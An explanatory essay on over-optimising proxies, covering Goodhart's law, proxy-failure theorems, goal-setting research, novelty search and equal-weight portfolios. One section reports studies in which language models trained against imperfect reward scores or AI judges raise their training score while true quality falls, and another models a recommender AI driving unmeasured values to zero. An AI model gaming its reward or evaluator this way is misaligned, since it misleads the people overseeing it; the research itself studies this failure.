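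Goodhart's law was originally narrower than the popular version. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing a high score also selects for noise. This is also known as the optimiser's curse, and it affects a donor who funds the charity with the highest estimated impact. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to overcome because one can correct for it with Bayesian reasoning, such as shrinkage.

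Extremal Goodhart happens when someone pushes a proxy to values where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose the people at a charity who work 45 hours a week achieve more than those who work 35. An employee who concludes that 90 hours would be even better is relying on a pattern that nobody has observed at 90 hours. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a simple formula may fit ordinary cases well because the terms it omits are small there. In the toy model, for example, the damage at half effort is only 0.001, so someone who had studied only people making a moderate effort would not find it in the data. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as the system is scaled up.

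A proxy can also fail because someone acts on it directly, which is called causal Goodhart. A teacher who changes her pupils' grades doesn't teach them anything. Well-run charities may tend to publish long evaluation reports, but a director who tells her staff to write longer ones won't improve how her charity is run.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began to breed the snakes. A donor who pays orphanages for each child they house gives them a similar reason to recruit children whose parents are alive.

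The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional category doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The objection to the regressional category matters here because noise that affects all options equally only causes disappointment, while the other three forms can leave someone worse off than if she had not optimised at all. Ord's runner is mostly a case of extremal Goodhart, since running improves her life over the range most runners reach.

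### Why the best for one thing is seldom the best for another

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, argues in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* that the best option for one goal is unlikely to also be the best for another, even when the two goals tend to go together. He imagines Oliver, who has concluded that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she is mainly interested in human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. She has good reason to suspect that he likes opera and is looking for arguments to support it.

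Lewis gives two reasons why the same option rarely comes top on both counts. One is trade-offs. In the general population, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one in ways that make them worse at the other. The other reason is chance, which he had explained in *Why the tails come apart* (2015). Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. People at least three standard deviations above average in intelligence outnumber those at least four above by more than forty to one. The larger group will contain more people who are also exceptionally conscientious, and one of them will probably be richer than anyone in the smaller group, even though extra intelligence never reduces wealth.

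The gap can be large. If the effects of 100 charities on two goals have a correlation of 0.5, the best charity for the first goal will, on average, be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for that goal but only 1.25 above it for the second. The best charity for the second goal would score about 2.5 on it. Lewis gives a similar example, in which a score four standard deviations above average on one thing predicts a score two above average on the other. He attributes this to an R-square of 0.5, but it follows from a correlation of 0.5, which is an R-square of 0.25.

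The same option is more likely to be best for both goals if there are few options, if the correlation is very strong, or if the distributions have heavy tails, so that a few extreme cases stand far apart from the rest. Weaker claims of convergence are also much easier to believe. Lewis doubts that a vegan diet is best for all of animals, the environment, health and taste, but he finds it quite plausible that it is best for animals and generally better than a meat-eating diet for health and the environment.

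If only chance separates a proxy from the goal, the option that scores highest on the proxy is still the best guess for the goal, just as a 6'11" player is a better bet at basketball than a 6'4" one. Pushing the proxy harder then brings less than one might hope, but it doesn't backfire. The outcome gets worse when options reach the top of the proxy ranking by sacrificing the goal.

### When an incomplete goal must end badly

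*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when trade-offs of this kind are bound to make things worse. The paper is about an AI system whose designer cannot write down everything she wants, but the mathematics applies to any optimiser with an incomplete goal.

The model describes the world by *L* attributes, each with a floor below which it cannot fall. True value, *U*, is continuous and rises with every attribute. A cost function, *C*, also rises with every attribute, and only states where *C* ≤ 0 are feasible. More of any attribute is therefore better, but resources are limited. The optimiser's proxy covers fewer than *L* attributes and rises with each one it covers. The optimiser moves through feasible states to raise the proxy as far as possible.

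Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy covers, so the proxy could not yet have been at its maximum.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system maximises a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 3 each and the other two at 6 each, for a total of 18. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when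 all four are at 5. But shifting more resources still raises the proxy, so the system continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, diversity and wellbeing at zero, and a total of 14.1.

The second theorem is about how much true value can be lost. Its condition is that, for every number *u*, the set of states with *C* ≤ 0 and *U* ≥ *u* is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if any such proxy can lead to unlimited losses. More exactly, for any level *u*, any such proxy and any attribute it leaves out, optimising the proxy eventually brings true value down to *u* or lower if the attribute's floor is low enough.

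One set of assumptions that guarantees this condition relies mainly on diminishing returns. Value and cost must each be a sum over the attributes, extra units must always cost at least some minimum amount, and the value gained per unit of cost must never rise and must shrink towards zero as an attribute grows. Each further unit of resources then adds less and less value through the attributes in the proxy, while taking it from a neglected attribute does at least as much harm as before. The losses have no limit if the neglected attribute can keep falling.

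### Objections to the theorem

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks the compactness condition is the wrong explanation of why proxies fail. The condition is too weak in one way, because it shows only that the proxy would do great harm if the floors were low enough, and they might not be. In Neth's example, happiness *x* and beauty *y* cannot fall below zero, the cost limit is 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* ≤ 20, and true value is *x* + *y*. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with no beauty and a total value of about 4.25. The compactness condition holds whether she started with 3 of each or 2 of each, but she loses 1.75 in the first case and gains 0.25 in the second.

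The condition is also too strong, because it rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. On such a view, every feasible state is at least as good as some low *u*, and the set of all those states is not bounded. But proxies can fail even if there is a worst possible outcome, as Neth shows by squeezing the true values in the example onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing their order. Maximising happiness still leads to the same state, and that state is still worse than many others, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

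Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor. The first theorem then implies that maximising the proxy can never lead to the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some missing attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. In the happiness example, Actual Balance holds for the person who starts with 3 of each but not for the one who starts with 2.

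Neth illustrates this with a university department that counts publications. The department may do well to accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them, but no number of papers will make up for a complete lack of significance.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it stipulates that losing the missing attribute would be worse than the status quo. Its advantage is that people can check whether it applies to them by asking whether the measure leaves out anything whose complete loss no gain on the measure could make up for. Most people would name their health or their closest relationships.

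Neth says that these results describe the long run. They don't show how soon a proxy will start to do harm, or whether anyone will push it that far. They also assume that the optimiser can turn the neglected things into the measured ones. A donor who looks for the lowest cost per life saved can't turn the world's beauty into bed nets, but she can use up her own time, money, health and friendships, and other people's trust. Neth grants that the optimiser's lack of control might prevent failure, but thinks it unwise to count on this.

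Neth concludes that the metrics of effective altruism and cost-benefit analysis are proxies, so procedures that maximise them are often self-defeating in the long run. This seems too pessimistic about a donor who gives away a tenth of her income and uses a metric to choose where to give it, but it is much more convincing about someone who arranges her whole life around one metric.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the optimiser holds every neglected attribute constant, and show that regularly updating the proxy can work too. Neth replies that both remedies may require people to measure things that were too hard to measure in the first place.

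### A parallel from AI training

Ord and Karnofsky both compare a person who maximises one thing with an AI system that does the same, and researchers have measured the effect in AI training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against an imperfect score. Quality, as judged by a separate model standing in for people, first rose and then fell. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when a weaker AI judge marked a model's answers against a checklist during training. A stronger judge graded the model on separate medical questions every 20 steps. Its score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The early improvement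 doesn't always appear. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal reasoning, accuracy fell from 50 to 44 to 33 per cent over three early checkpoints while the training score rose. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that more data raises the limit slowly. They derive a rule under which the amount of optimisation a score can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons it was learned from, so in the simplest case, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles it.

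### When a proxy is safe to push hard

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy score that overstates every option by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so maximising it does no harm. Maximising becomes dangerous when the errors are larger for the options the optimiser favours.

How badly a proxy fails at the extreme depends heavily on the size of its rarest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus a random error. When the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the top-scoring options tend to have lower true values as their scores rise.

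A simpler case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the true values of some projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the ordinary errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5. One estimate in a hundred also contains a spreadsheet error that adds 10. Projects that score 3 are worth about 2.4 on average, but projects that score 10 are worth about zero, because their scores almost certainly include the spreadsheet error. A donor can therefore trust a high score much more if she knows that no error could be larger than the real differences between projects.

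The risk of leaving a value out of a proxy depends mainly on whether the optimiser can trade that value away. Comparing two malaria charities by cost per life saved is fairly safe, because the donor is spending a fixed sum and both charities do similar work. Maximising working hours is much riskier, because the extra hours can take time from almost everything else in life. A proxy is also safer within the range where people have already seen it work, which is one reason a 50-hour week is less risky than a 90-hour one.

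Giving up proxies altogether can also make outcomes worse. Lewis notes that some things are so hard to estimate directly that a proxy does better, as long as it tracks the truth more closely than the direct estimates do. Neth suggests comparing what we would have to give up to find and maximise the true value with the loss from maximising the proxy. In the happiness example, the best feasible total is 6.64 and the proxy leads to 4.25, so it would be worth sacrificing up to about 2.4 to find out what really matters and pursue that instead.

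In practice, people rarely know how large that loss is, and they can't learn it from the proxy, which keeps rising after true value has started to fall. Yang and colleagues noticed the decline only because they had a second judge whose scores weren't used in training. Someone pushing hard on one measure of her impact needs a similar check, such as a friend who doesn't care about the measure and will tell her when the rest of her life is getting worse.

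## How a fixed target narrows what people notice

A friend like this is useful because people with a fixed target may stop noticing what lies outside it. This can happen even if they haven't left anything out of their goal by mistake. If asked, they would agree at once that safety or friendship matters, but neither comes to mind while they are working towards a number.

### From a specific goal to a blind spot

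Most research on how targets narrow attention is about people at work. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) explains that a specific goal gives people a clear standard for judging their progress, so they concentrate on whatever affects that progress. This focus is a large part of why goals work, since people without a goal may spread their attention over too many things. But attention is limited, so concentrating on the goal leaves less of it for everything else.

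In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, participants watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted the passes between players in white shirts. Partway through, someone in a black gorilla suit walked into the middle of the screen, pounded their chest and walked off. Most participants did not notice. Ignoring everything black probably helped them count, so their narrow focus was a mistake only if the gorilla mattered.

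Barry Staw and Richard Boettger (1990) asked students to proofread a paragraph, supposedly for a brochure promoting their business college, that contained both grammatical mistakes and blatant errors of content. They told some students to correct the grammar, others to correct the content, and others simply to do their best. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error. The vaguer instruction served the college better, because a brochure needs both correct grammar and accurate content.

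The result doesn't prove that the other students failed to see the errors. A student told to correct the grammar might have spotted a false claim and left it alone because fixing it didn't seem to be her job. Staw and Boettger wrote that goals "inform the individual about what behavior is valued and appropriate". Someone who sets her own target has no employer's wishes to guess at, so only the effect on attention would apply to her in full.

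Adding a second goal may not help much. In another experiment that Ordóñez and colleagues describe, participants choosing stocks had goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were hard, they sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. If a careers charity counts the people it advises and then adds a goal for good advice, its staff could easily do the same.

Real disasters often involve more than inattention. In the late 1960s Ford set out to produce a car, the Pinto, that would weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, in time for 1970. By Ordóñez and colleagues' account, managers signed off safety checks that nobody had carried out, and the fuel tank proved liable to catch fire in a collision. The managers may have overlooked safety in the rush. But when Ford later discovered the fault, executives kept the design because they calculated that lawsuits would cost less than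 fixing it. Narrowed attention can't explain that decision, because they knew about the danger when they made it.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Familiar ways of doing things often carry tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. Bob lost some of this knowledge when he looked beyond taxis and trains. A target makes such losses more likely, because people who judge every habit by its effect on the target tend to drop the habits they can't justify. Suppose a grant-maker wants to process as many applications as possible, and stops visiting applicants because the visits rarely change a score on her form. The visits may have been how she sensed that a director was exhausted or that his staff were afraid of him. The form doesn't record such things, so she won't notice that she is missing them.

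The closest experimental evidence concerns practised skills. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, a 2005 working paper by Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, reviews research on choking under pressure. People perform well-practised skills automatically, but when they badly want to succeed they may start to control each movement consciously, which works less well. For example, a golfer can spoil her swing by thinking about it. One Australian study found that elite basketball players shot free throws worse in games than in training.

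Choosing a grant is not much like shooting a free throw, so this supports the argument about familiar options only by analogy. Habits can also preserve old mistakes. The grant-maker should try to find out what purpose her visits serve before giving them up, but if she looks hard and finds no purpose, she may be right to stop.

### When the stakes are very high

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues quote the economist Richard Thaler describing how economists dismiss experiments that reveal poor decisions: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right."

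Ariely and colleagues tested whether very large rewards improve performance. In 2002, 87 people in a rural Indian town played six games that mainly required concentration, dexterity or creativity. The researchers randomly assigned each player a maximum prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. Average spending in rural India was about 495 rupees per person per month, so the largest prize was worth most of a month's spending. Players won the full prize for a "very good" performance, half for a "good" one and otherwise nothing.

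| Maximum prize per game | Share of possible earnings won | Share of games played at the "very good" level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rupees | 35.4% | 25.6% |
| 40 rupees | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| 400 rupees | 19.5% | 6.3% |

To win the full prize in one game, players had to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame within two minutes. A quarter of the players offered the smallest prize and a third of those offered the middle prize managed it, but nobody offered the largest prize did.

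Very high rewards did harm "with some important exceptions", according to the abstract of the 2009 published version. In a game of throwing balls at a target, the highest-paid group won a slightly larger share of its possible earnings than the lowest-paid group. In a second experiment, 24 students at MIT could earn up to $30 or up to $300 for each of two tasks. The larger sum made them worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to ten, but better at alternately pressing two keys, which takes only effort.

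A third experiment tested the effect of an audience instead of money. Thirty-nine people in Chicago earned 33 cents for each anagram they solved. They solved an average of 1.16 out of three when working privately and 0.67 when the rest of the group was watching.

Narrowed attention is one possible explanation, especially for the metal-piece puzzle, since creative solutions often depend on unusual connections. But it doesn't explain why the highest-paid group also did worse at remembering sequences of lights, where one would expect concentration to help. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people may also have become too agitated, taken conscious control of automatic skills, or been thinking about the money. The experiments can't separate these causes. All three Indian groups also had fixed performance levels to reach, so comparing them shows the effect of raising the reward, not of having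 a target.

### The dispute over goal setting

Ordóñez and colleagues accept that goals usually work. Across hundreds of experiments with thousands of participants, people with specific, challenging goals have outperformed people who were just trying to do their best. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the leading psychologists in this field, concluded that performance rises steadily with a goal's difficulty, as long as the person is committed to the goal, able to reach it and has no conflicting goals. That last condition excludes many of the cases that matter here, because anyone who wants to meet a target and also stay healthy, honest or safe has goals that may conflict.

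*Goals Gone Wild* argued that managers should treat goal setting like a prescription drug, dosing it carefully and watching for side effects. Locke and Latham replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They complained that the case against goals consisted largely of anecdotes. They also asked whether one experiment cited in *Goals Gone Wild* was typical. In it, people with specific, challenging goals were more likely to overstate their results.

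Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) agreed in their reply, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, that it was not typical, but said this was their point. Goal-setting experiments usually give participants no chance to cheat, take unhealthy risks or neglect something that nobody is measuring. This is a strong argument, because an experiment that counts only correct sums will not reveal what people ignored while adding, however often it is repeated.

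Their anecdotes are much weaker evidence. In 2002 General Motors had 28.2 per cent of the American market for cars and light trucks and set itself a goal of 29 per cent. Executives wore pins with the number 29, and the company offered more interest-free loans while losing money on each vehicle. This may have helped push it towards bankruptcy, but nobody knows what its executives would have done without the pins. Lists of disasters also leave out firms that set ambitious goals and came to no harm.

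Locke and Latham's complaint is also partly justified in the case of New York cab drivers, who stopped work early on days when they were earning well. *Goals Gone Wild* says they did so because they had daily earnings goals. Ariely and colleagues, who include one of the economists behind the cab study, say only that the economists speculated about such a target. If the explanation is right, the drivers considered one day at a time and missed the chance to earn more over a week. Their mistake was to stop too soon, so a fixed target can also lead people to optimise too little.

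Latham and Locke (2009), in *Science and Ethics*, responded by asking what should count as evidence against goal setting. The most useful evidence would come from experiments that set a target for one thing and measure the others, as the proofreading study did. Existing research provides convincing evidence that targets improve what people are aiming at, but much less evidence about what happens to the rest.

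When a task is complex, a hard goal may even worsen performance on the measure it targets. *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (Seijts, Latham and colleagues, 2004) acknowledges that goal-setting studies typically use straightforward tasks that reward effort and persistence. Earley, Connolly and Ekegren expected the benefit of hard goals to disappear or reverse on unfamiliar tasks that people can approach in many ways (*Goals, Strategy Development, and Task Performance*). In the first of their three experiments, 34 students predicted the value of 100 companies' stock from three cues, with either a hard goal or an instruction to do their best. Ordóñez and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that hard goals can make people learn less and perform worse on complex tasks. Someone anxious to hit a number has less reason to try a method that might teach her something useful for later if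 it might also lower her current score.

Pressure may make this worse. Anderson (2013), in *Goal Clarity, Criticality and Performance*, gave 214 students no goal, a vague goal or a highly specified one, and varied how important the task seemed. Clearer goals improved performance. Stressing the task's importance did not affect the performance of students with a vague goal or none, but it lowered the performance of those with a highly specified goal.

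Government Executive's *Setting Goals Around Tasks, Not Outcomes, is the Best Way to Improve* (2017) reports two longer experiments that followed nearly 4,000 students through a university course. In one, students who set a goal of completing a certain number of practice tests were 5 per cent more likely to get a B+ or better than students who set no goal. In the other, students who aimed for a particular grade did no better or worse than those without a goal. The researchers didn't compare the two kinds of goal directly. Still, a plan to take practice tests gives students a next step, which they would have to work out for themselves if they only aimed for a B+.

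### When getting closer leads away from the goal

Even someone who notices everything can go wrong if she judges each step by how close it brings her to her target. Computer scientists call an objective deceptive when steps that look like progress lead to a dead end. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this with simulated robots in a maze.

A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the exit. An evolutionary algorithm tested many networks, kept those with the best scores, made random changes to them and tested again. In one version, a robot's score depended on how close it was to the exit when time ran out. In the other, the score measured novelty, meaning how far the robot finished from the places where the most similar robots had ended up, regardless of where the exit was.

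In an easier maze, scoring by closeness to the exit and scoring by novelty both solved the problem in all 40 runs, though scoring by closeness took three times as many attempts. A harder maze had dead ends near the exit, and the right route initially led away from it. Scoring by closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, and scoring by novelty solved it in 39. Keeping networks at random solved it in 4, so closeness was no better a guide than chance. Robots stuck in a dead end near the exit scored better than robots partway along the right route, so the algorithm discarded the more promising ones.

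The advantage largely disappeared when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls. Rewarding novelty then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and rewarding closeness in 2, not a significant difference. A robot could now reach endless new places outside the maze without getting better at finding its way through it. Searching for novelty works best when doing something new usually requires new skills. It also doesn't refine a solution after finding it, and Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that it is better in general.

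The novelty search also benefited from prior knowledge, because measuring novelty by where a robot finished makes sense only if one already knows that location matters in a maze. It also helped that almost nothing was lost when an attempt failed, since successful runs in the hard maze needed about 35,000 attempts on average. A person trying one project a day would need 96 years to make that many.

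*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) found a similar problem with pictures. On the website Picbreeder, people evolve images by repeatedly choosing the variations they like, and they can continue from images other users have made. One series of choices passed through shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and produced a skull after 74 generations, though nobody had been looking for one. Woolley and Stanley then gave Picbreeder's algorithm six of the site's images as targets and scored new images by their resemblance to the target. In 20 runs for each image, lasting up to 30,000 generations, the algorithm recreated the two simplest images 14 and 11 times and an eye once, but never produced the other three, including the skull.

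The early ancestors of the original eye looked nothing like an eye, so an algorithm that rewards resemblance to the eye would discard them. Woolley and Stanley point out that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make this problem worse.

But the comparison somewhat favours searching without a target. Woolley and Stanley picked the skull after somebody had found it, from among many images that might have turned out to be interesting. If Picbreeder's users started again without a target, they would probably find other good images and no skull. The users also chose images by eye, whereas the later experiment used an automatic score. Searching without a target is therefore much more promising for someone who would be happy with many different discoveries than for someone who needs a particular one.

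### Which findings apply to choosing projects

None of these experiments asked people to choose between altruistic projects. The proofreading study comes fairly close, because proofreading is similar to assessing a grant application against a scoring sheet. An assessor who reads an application looking for the things on the sheet can easily miss a serious problem that the sheet doesn't mention.

The gorilla experiment and the games in India are less relevant to someone choosing a project. The participants had seconds or minutes, whereas she can usually put the decision aside for a week or ask a colleague to review it. Very high stakes might well hurt her performance in a job interview or a pitch to a donor. If she believes that thousands of lives depend on her choice of career, she may feel even more pressure than someone playing for 400 rupees, but the experiments give little reason to think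 this would harm a decision she makes over several months.

The research on complex tasks matters more once she has started unfamiliar work. A charity in a new field needs to find out which methods work, and a demanding target for how many people it helps in its first year could discourage it from trying more than one. The course experiments suggest that a different kind of target, such as a number of small trials to run, would do less damage.

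Deceptive objectives are mainly a concern for people with distant goals. Someone who hopes to prevent pandemics may make more immediate progress by answering phones at a vaccine charity, but learn more useful skills by studying statistics for four years. The lesson applies most to a funder who can back many different projects and would welcome several kinds of success. It hardly applies to a donor choosing between two established malaria charities, because she can compare their results directly and doesn't need to work out how to reach a distant goal.

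## When simple rules beat calculated plans

Even a donor who can compare two charities' results directly may read too much into them. If she has only a few years of figures, part of the difference between the charities is luck. A method that is free to match every detail of those figures will match the luck too, which statisticians call overfitting, so the plan it ranks first may not work best in future.

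### Bias, variance and noise

A forecasting method's average squared error is the sum of its squared bias, its variance and noise. Bias is how far the method's forecasts are off on average, across all the datasets it might be given. Variance measures how much the forecasts change from one dataset to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could forecast. Simple methods tend to have more bias than flexible ones but less variance.

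Suppose a foundation funds ten programmes. In the long run they help an average of 10 people per £1,000, with a standard deviation of 1 between programmes. Each programme's yearly results vary around its long-run average with a standard deviation of 3. The foundation has four years of results and wants to forecast the fifth. It could use each programme's own average, use the average of all ten for every programme, or blend the two, giving a third of the weight to the programme's own average.

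| Forecast | Squared error on past years | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Squared error on next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own average | 6.75 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 9.00 | 11.25 |
| Overall average | 9.78 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 9.00 | 10.23 |
| Blend | 8.09 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 9.00 | 9.89 |

The programmes' own averages forecast the next year worst, even though they fit the past results best. Using the overall average for every programme adds 1 to the error because it ignores the differences between programmes, but estimating those differences from four years of results adds about 2. With nine or more years of results, the programmes' own averages would forecast better than the overall average.

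A foundation that has to pick one programme can't use the overall average to choose, though, because it is the same for all ten. The programme with the highest average of its own is still the best bet, because all ten estimates are equally noisy. Overfitting does more damage when a decision depends on the size of the differences, such as how much money to move from one programme to another.

### Dividing money equally

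The best-known test of this comes from investment. In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to find the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. To use his mean-variance method, investors have to estimate the average return of every asset and how the returns vary together, usually from past prices. The simple alternative is to put the same amount into each asset. A rabbi quoted in the Talmud similarly recommended keeping a third of one's wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand.

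In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 calculated portfolios with an equal split on seven datasets. None was consistently better than the equal split. They measured each portfolio's Sharpe ratio (its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns), the riskless return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio, and the amount of trading each strategy required.

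For their 2006 draft, *1/N*, they calculated the portfolios each month from the previous 120 months of returns and recorded how these did in the following month. On a dataset of American industry sectors, the plain mean-variance portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when they calculated and tested it on the same data. On new months its ratio was 0.08, while the equal split's was 0.19.

A small error in an estimated return can have a huge effect on the calculated portfolio. DeMiguel and colleagues imagine two assets that both truly return 8 per cent a year, have the same risk and move almost exactly together. The best portfolio holds half of each. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the calculated portfolio puts 635 per cent of her money into it and minus 535 per cent into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the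 first.

DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data the plain method would need to win. In the simplest case, where only the average returns are unknown, it beats the equal split on average if

*S*²(best) − *S*²(equal) > *N*/*M*

Here *S*(best) is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio, *S*(equal) is that of the equal split, *N* is the number of assets and *M* is the number of months of data. For the American stock market they used ratios of 0.15 and 0.12. The left side is then 0.0081, so 25 assets need about 3,100 months of data, or more than 250 years, and 50 assets need twice as much.

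These figures, often quoted as a general verdict on calculation, depend heavily on how little the best portfolio could gain over the equal split. If the best portfolio had a ratio of 0.40 and the equal split 0.20, the same formula would require only about 210 months of data for 25 assets. DeMiguel and colleagues expect calculation to win when there are few assets, plenty of data and a portfolio much better than the equal split. They used the equal split as a benchmark and said they were not recommending it.

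Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain why there may be little to gain from calculating the best portfolio. If a single factor, such as the overall market, drives all returns, and the risks peculiar to each asset average out, then the equal split approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows. In their simulations, the best portfolio had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.50, and the equal split reached 0.41 with five assets and 0.49 with fifty. Real shares don't fit this model perfectly. When Yuan and Zhou sorted S&P 500 companies by size and calculated the best portfolio with hindsight, its ratio was two to three times that of the equal split.

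### Attempts to beat the equal split

Critics replied that DeMiguel and colleagues had given the calculated portfolios poor information. *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, by Collins, reports that Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) objected to short samples. Over the five years to February 2009, just after the financial crisis, American shares returned minus 5.66 per cent and bonds about 3 per cent. No sensible investor would have expected this to continue, because if investors had, nobody would have held shares. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer samples, or just plausible guesses, the calculated portfolios beat the equal split.

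Restricting the calculation also helps. DeMiguel and colleagues found that portfolios did much better when the calculation ignored estimated returns, minimised only risk and ruled out selling borrowed assets. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof by Jagannathan and Ma that banning such sales has the same effect on a minimum-risk portfolio as shrinking some of the estimates behind it, so a seemingly crude restriction can correct for error. Yuan and Zhou found that mixing the equal split with a calculated portfolio beats the equal split alone when there are few assets relative to the months of data.

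Several later papers reported methods that beat the equal split, but Collins notes that Hsu and colleagues (2018) attributed most of these successes to data snooping, in which researchers try many methods on the same historical data and publish the ones that work. This is itself a kind of overfitting. Collins had often told the story of the 500 years of data needed for 50 assets, but concluded that he should stop presenting it as established. He still thinks nobody has clearly shown that the complex methods are better.

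*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original test with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy won across all the datasets and measures. But the original strategies had a significantly better Sharpe ratio than the equal split in 19 of 72 comparisons, compared with 5 in the earlier paper. The significance threshold would produce about seven such results by luck if the strategies were really no better.

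Using all the earlier data instead of the last 120 months raised the plain mean-variance portfolio's ratio from 0.06 to 0.39 on the industry dataset, where the equal split had 0.22. On the sector dataset, the plain portfolio's ratio was still lower than the equal split's, at 0.12 compared with 0.22. So calculation can beat the equal split with enough data, but an investor can't easily tell in advance whether she has enough.

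### One good reason

Psychologists have found similar results with everyday judgements. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, review tests of a rule called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to guess which of two cities is larger. She starts with the most reliable cue, perhaps whether a city has a football team in the top league. If only one city does, she picks it and ignores everything else she knows. Otherwise she goes on to the next cue. Tallying, an even simpler rule, counts the cues that favour each option and gives them equal weight.

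Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared both rules with multiple regression, which calculates the best weight for every cue. They used 20 problems, such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, and fitted each method to half of the data before testing it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half best but predicted the second half worst. Take-the-best was the most accurate on average, although it used only 2.4 cues per judgement and the other two methods used 7.7. Before hearing this result, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

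The simple rules here would have been worth using even if gathering information and calculating had been effortless, whereas people usually defend rules of thumb for saving effort. This makes the finding relevant to over-optimisation, where trying to maximise impact leads to a worse choice.

Gigerenzer and Brighton think that less information is only sometimes better. Early research suggested that tallying does well when even the best weights would explain no more than half of the variation in outcomes, when there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and when the cues overlap. A grant-maker who scores applications on eight criteria and knows how 40 past grants turned out has five cases per criterion. She may well do better by adding up the scores than by calculating weights from those grants.

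### Better optimising or less of it

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that ignoring information is never the best policy. They begin with ridge regression, which chooses the weights **w** that minimise

(squared error on past data) + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ rises, the past data have less influence and the weights shrink towards zero. Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the forecaster knows in advance which way each cue points. The weights then become more nearly equal as they shrink, and in the limit the method just counts cues, as tallying does. They derive take-the-best in a similar way, from a model in which the overlap between cues has less and less influence. Each simple rule is therefore what a calculating forecaster would use if her prior beliefs were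 so strong that no data could change them.

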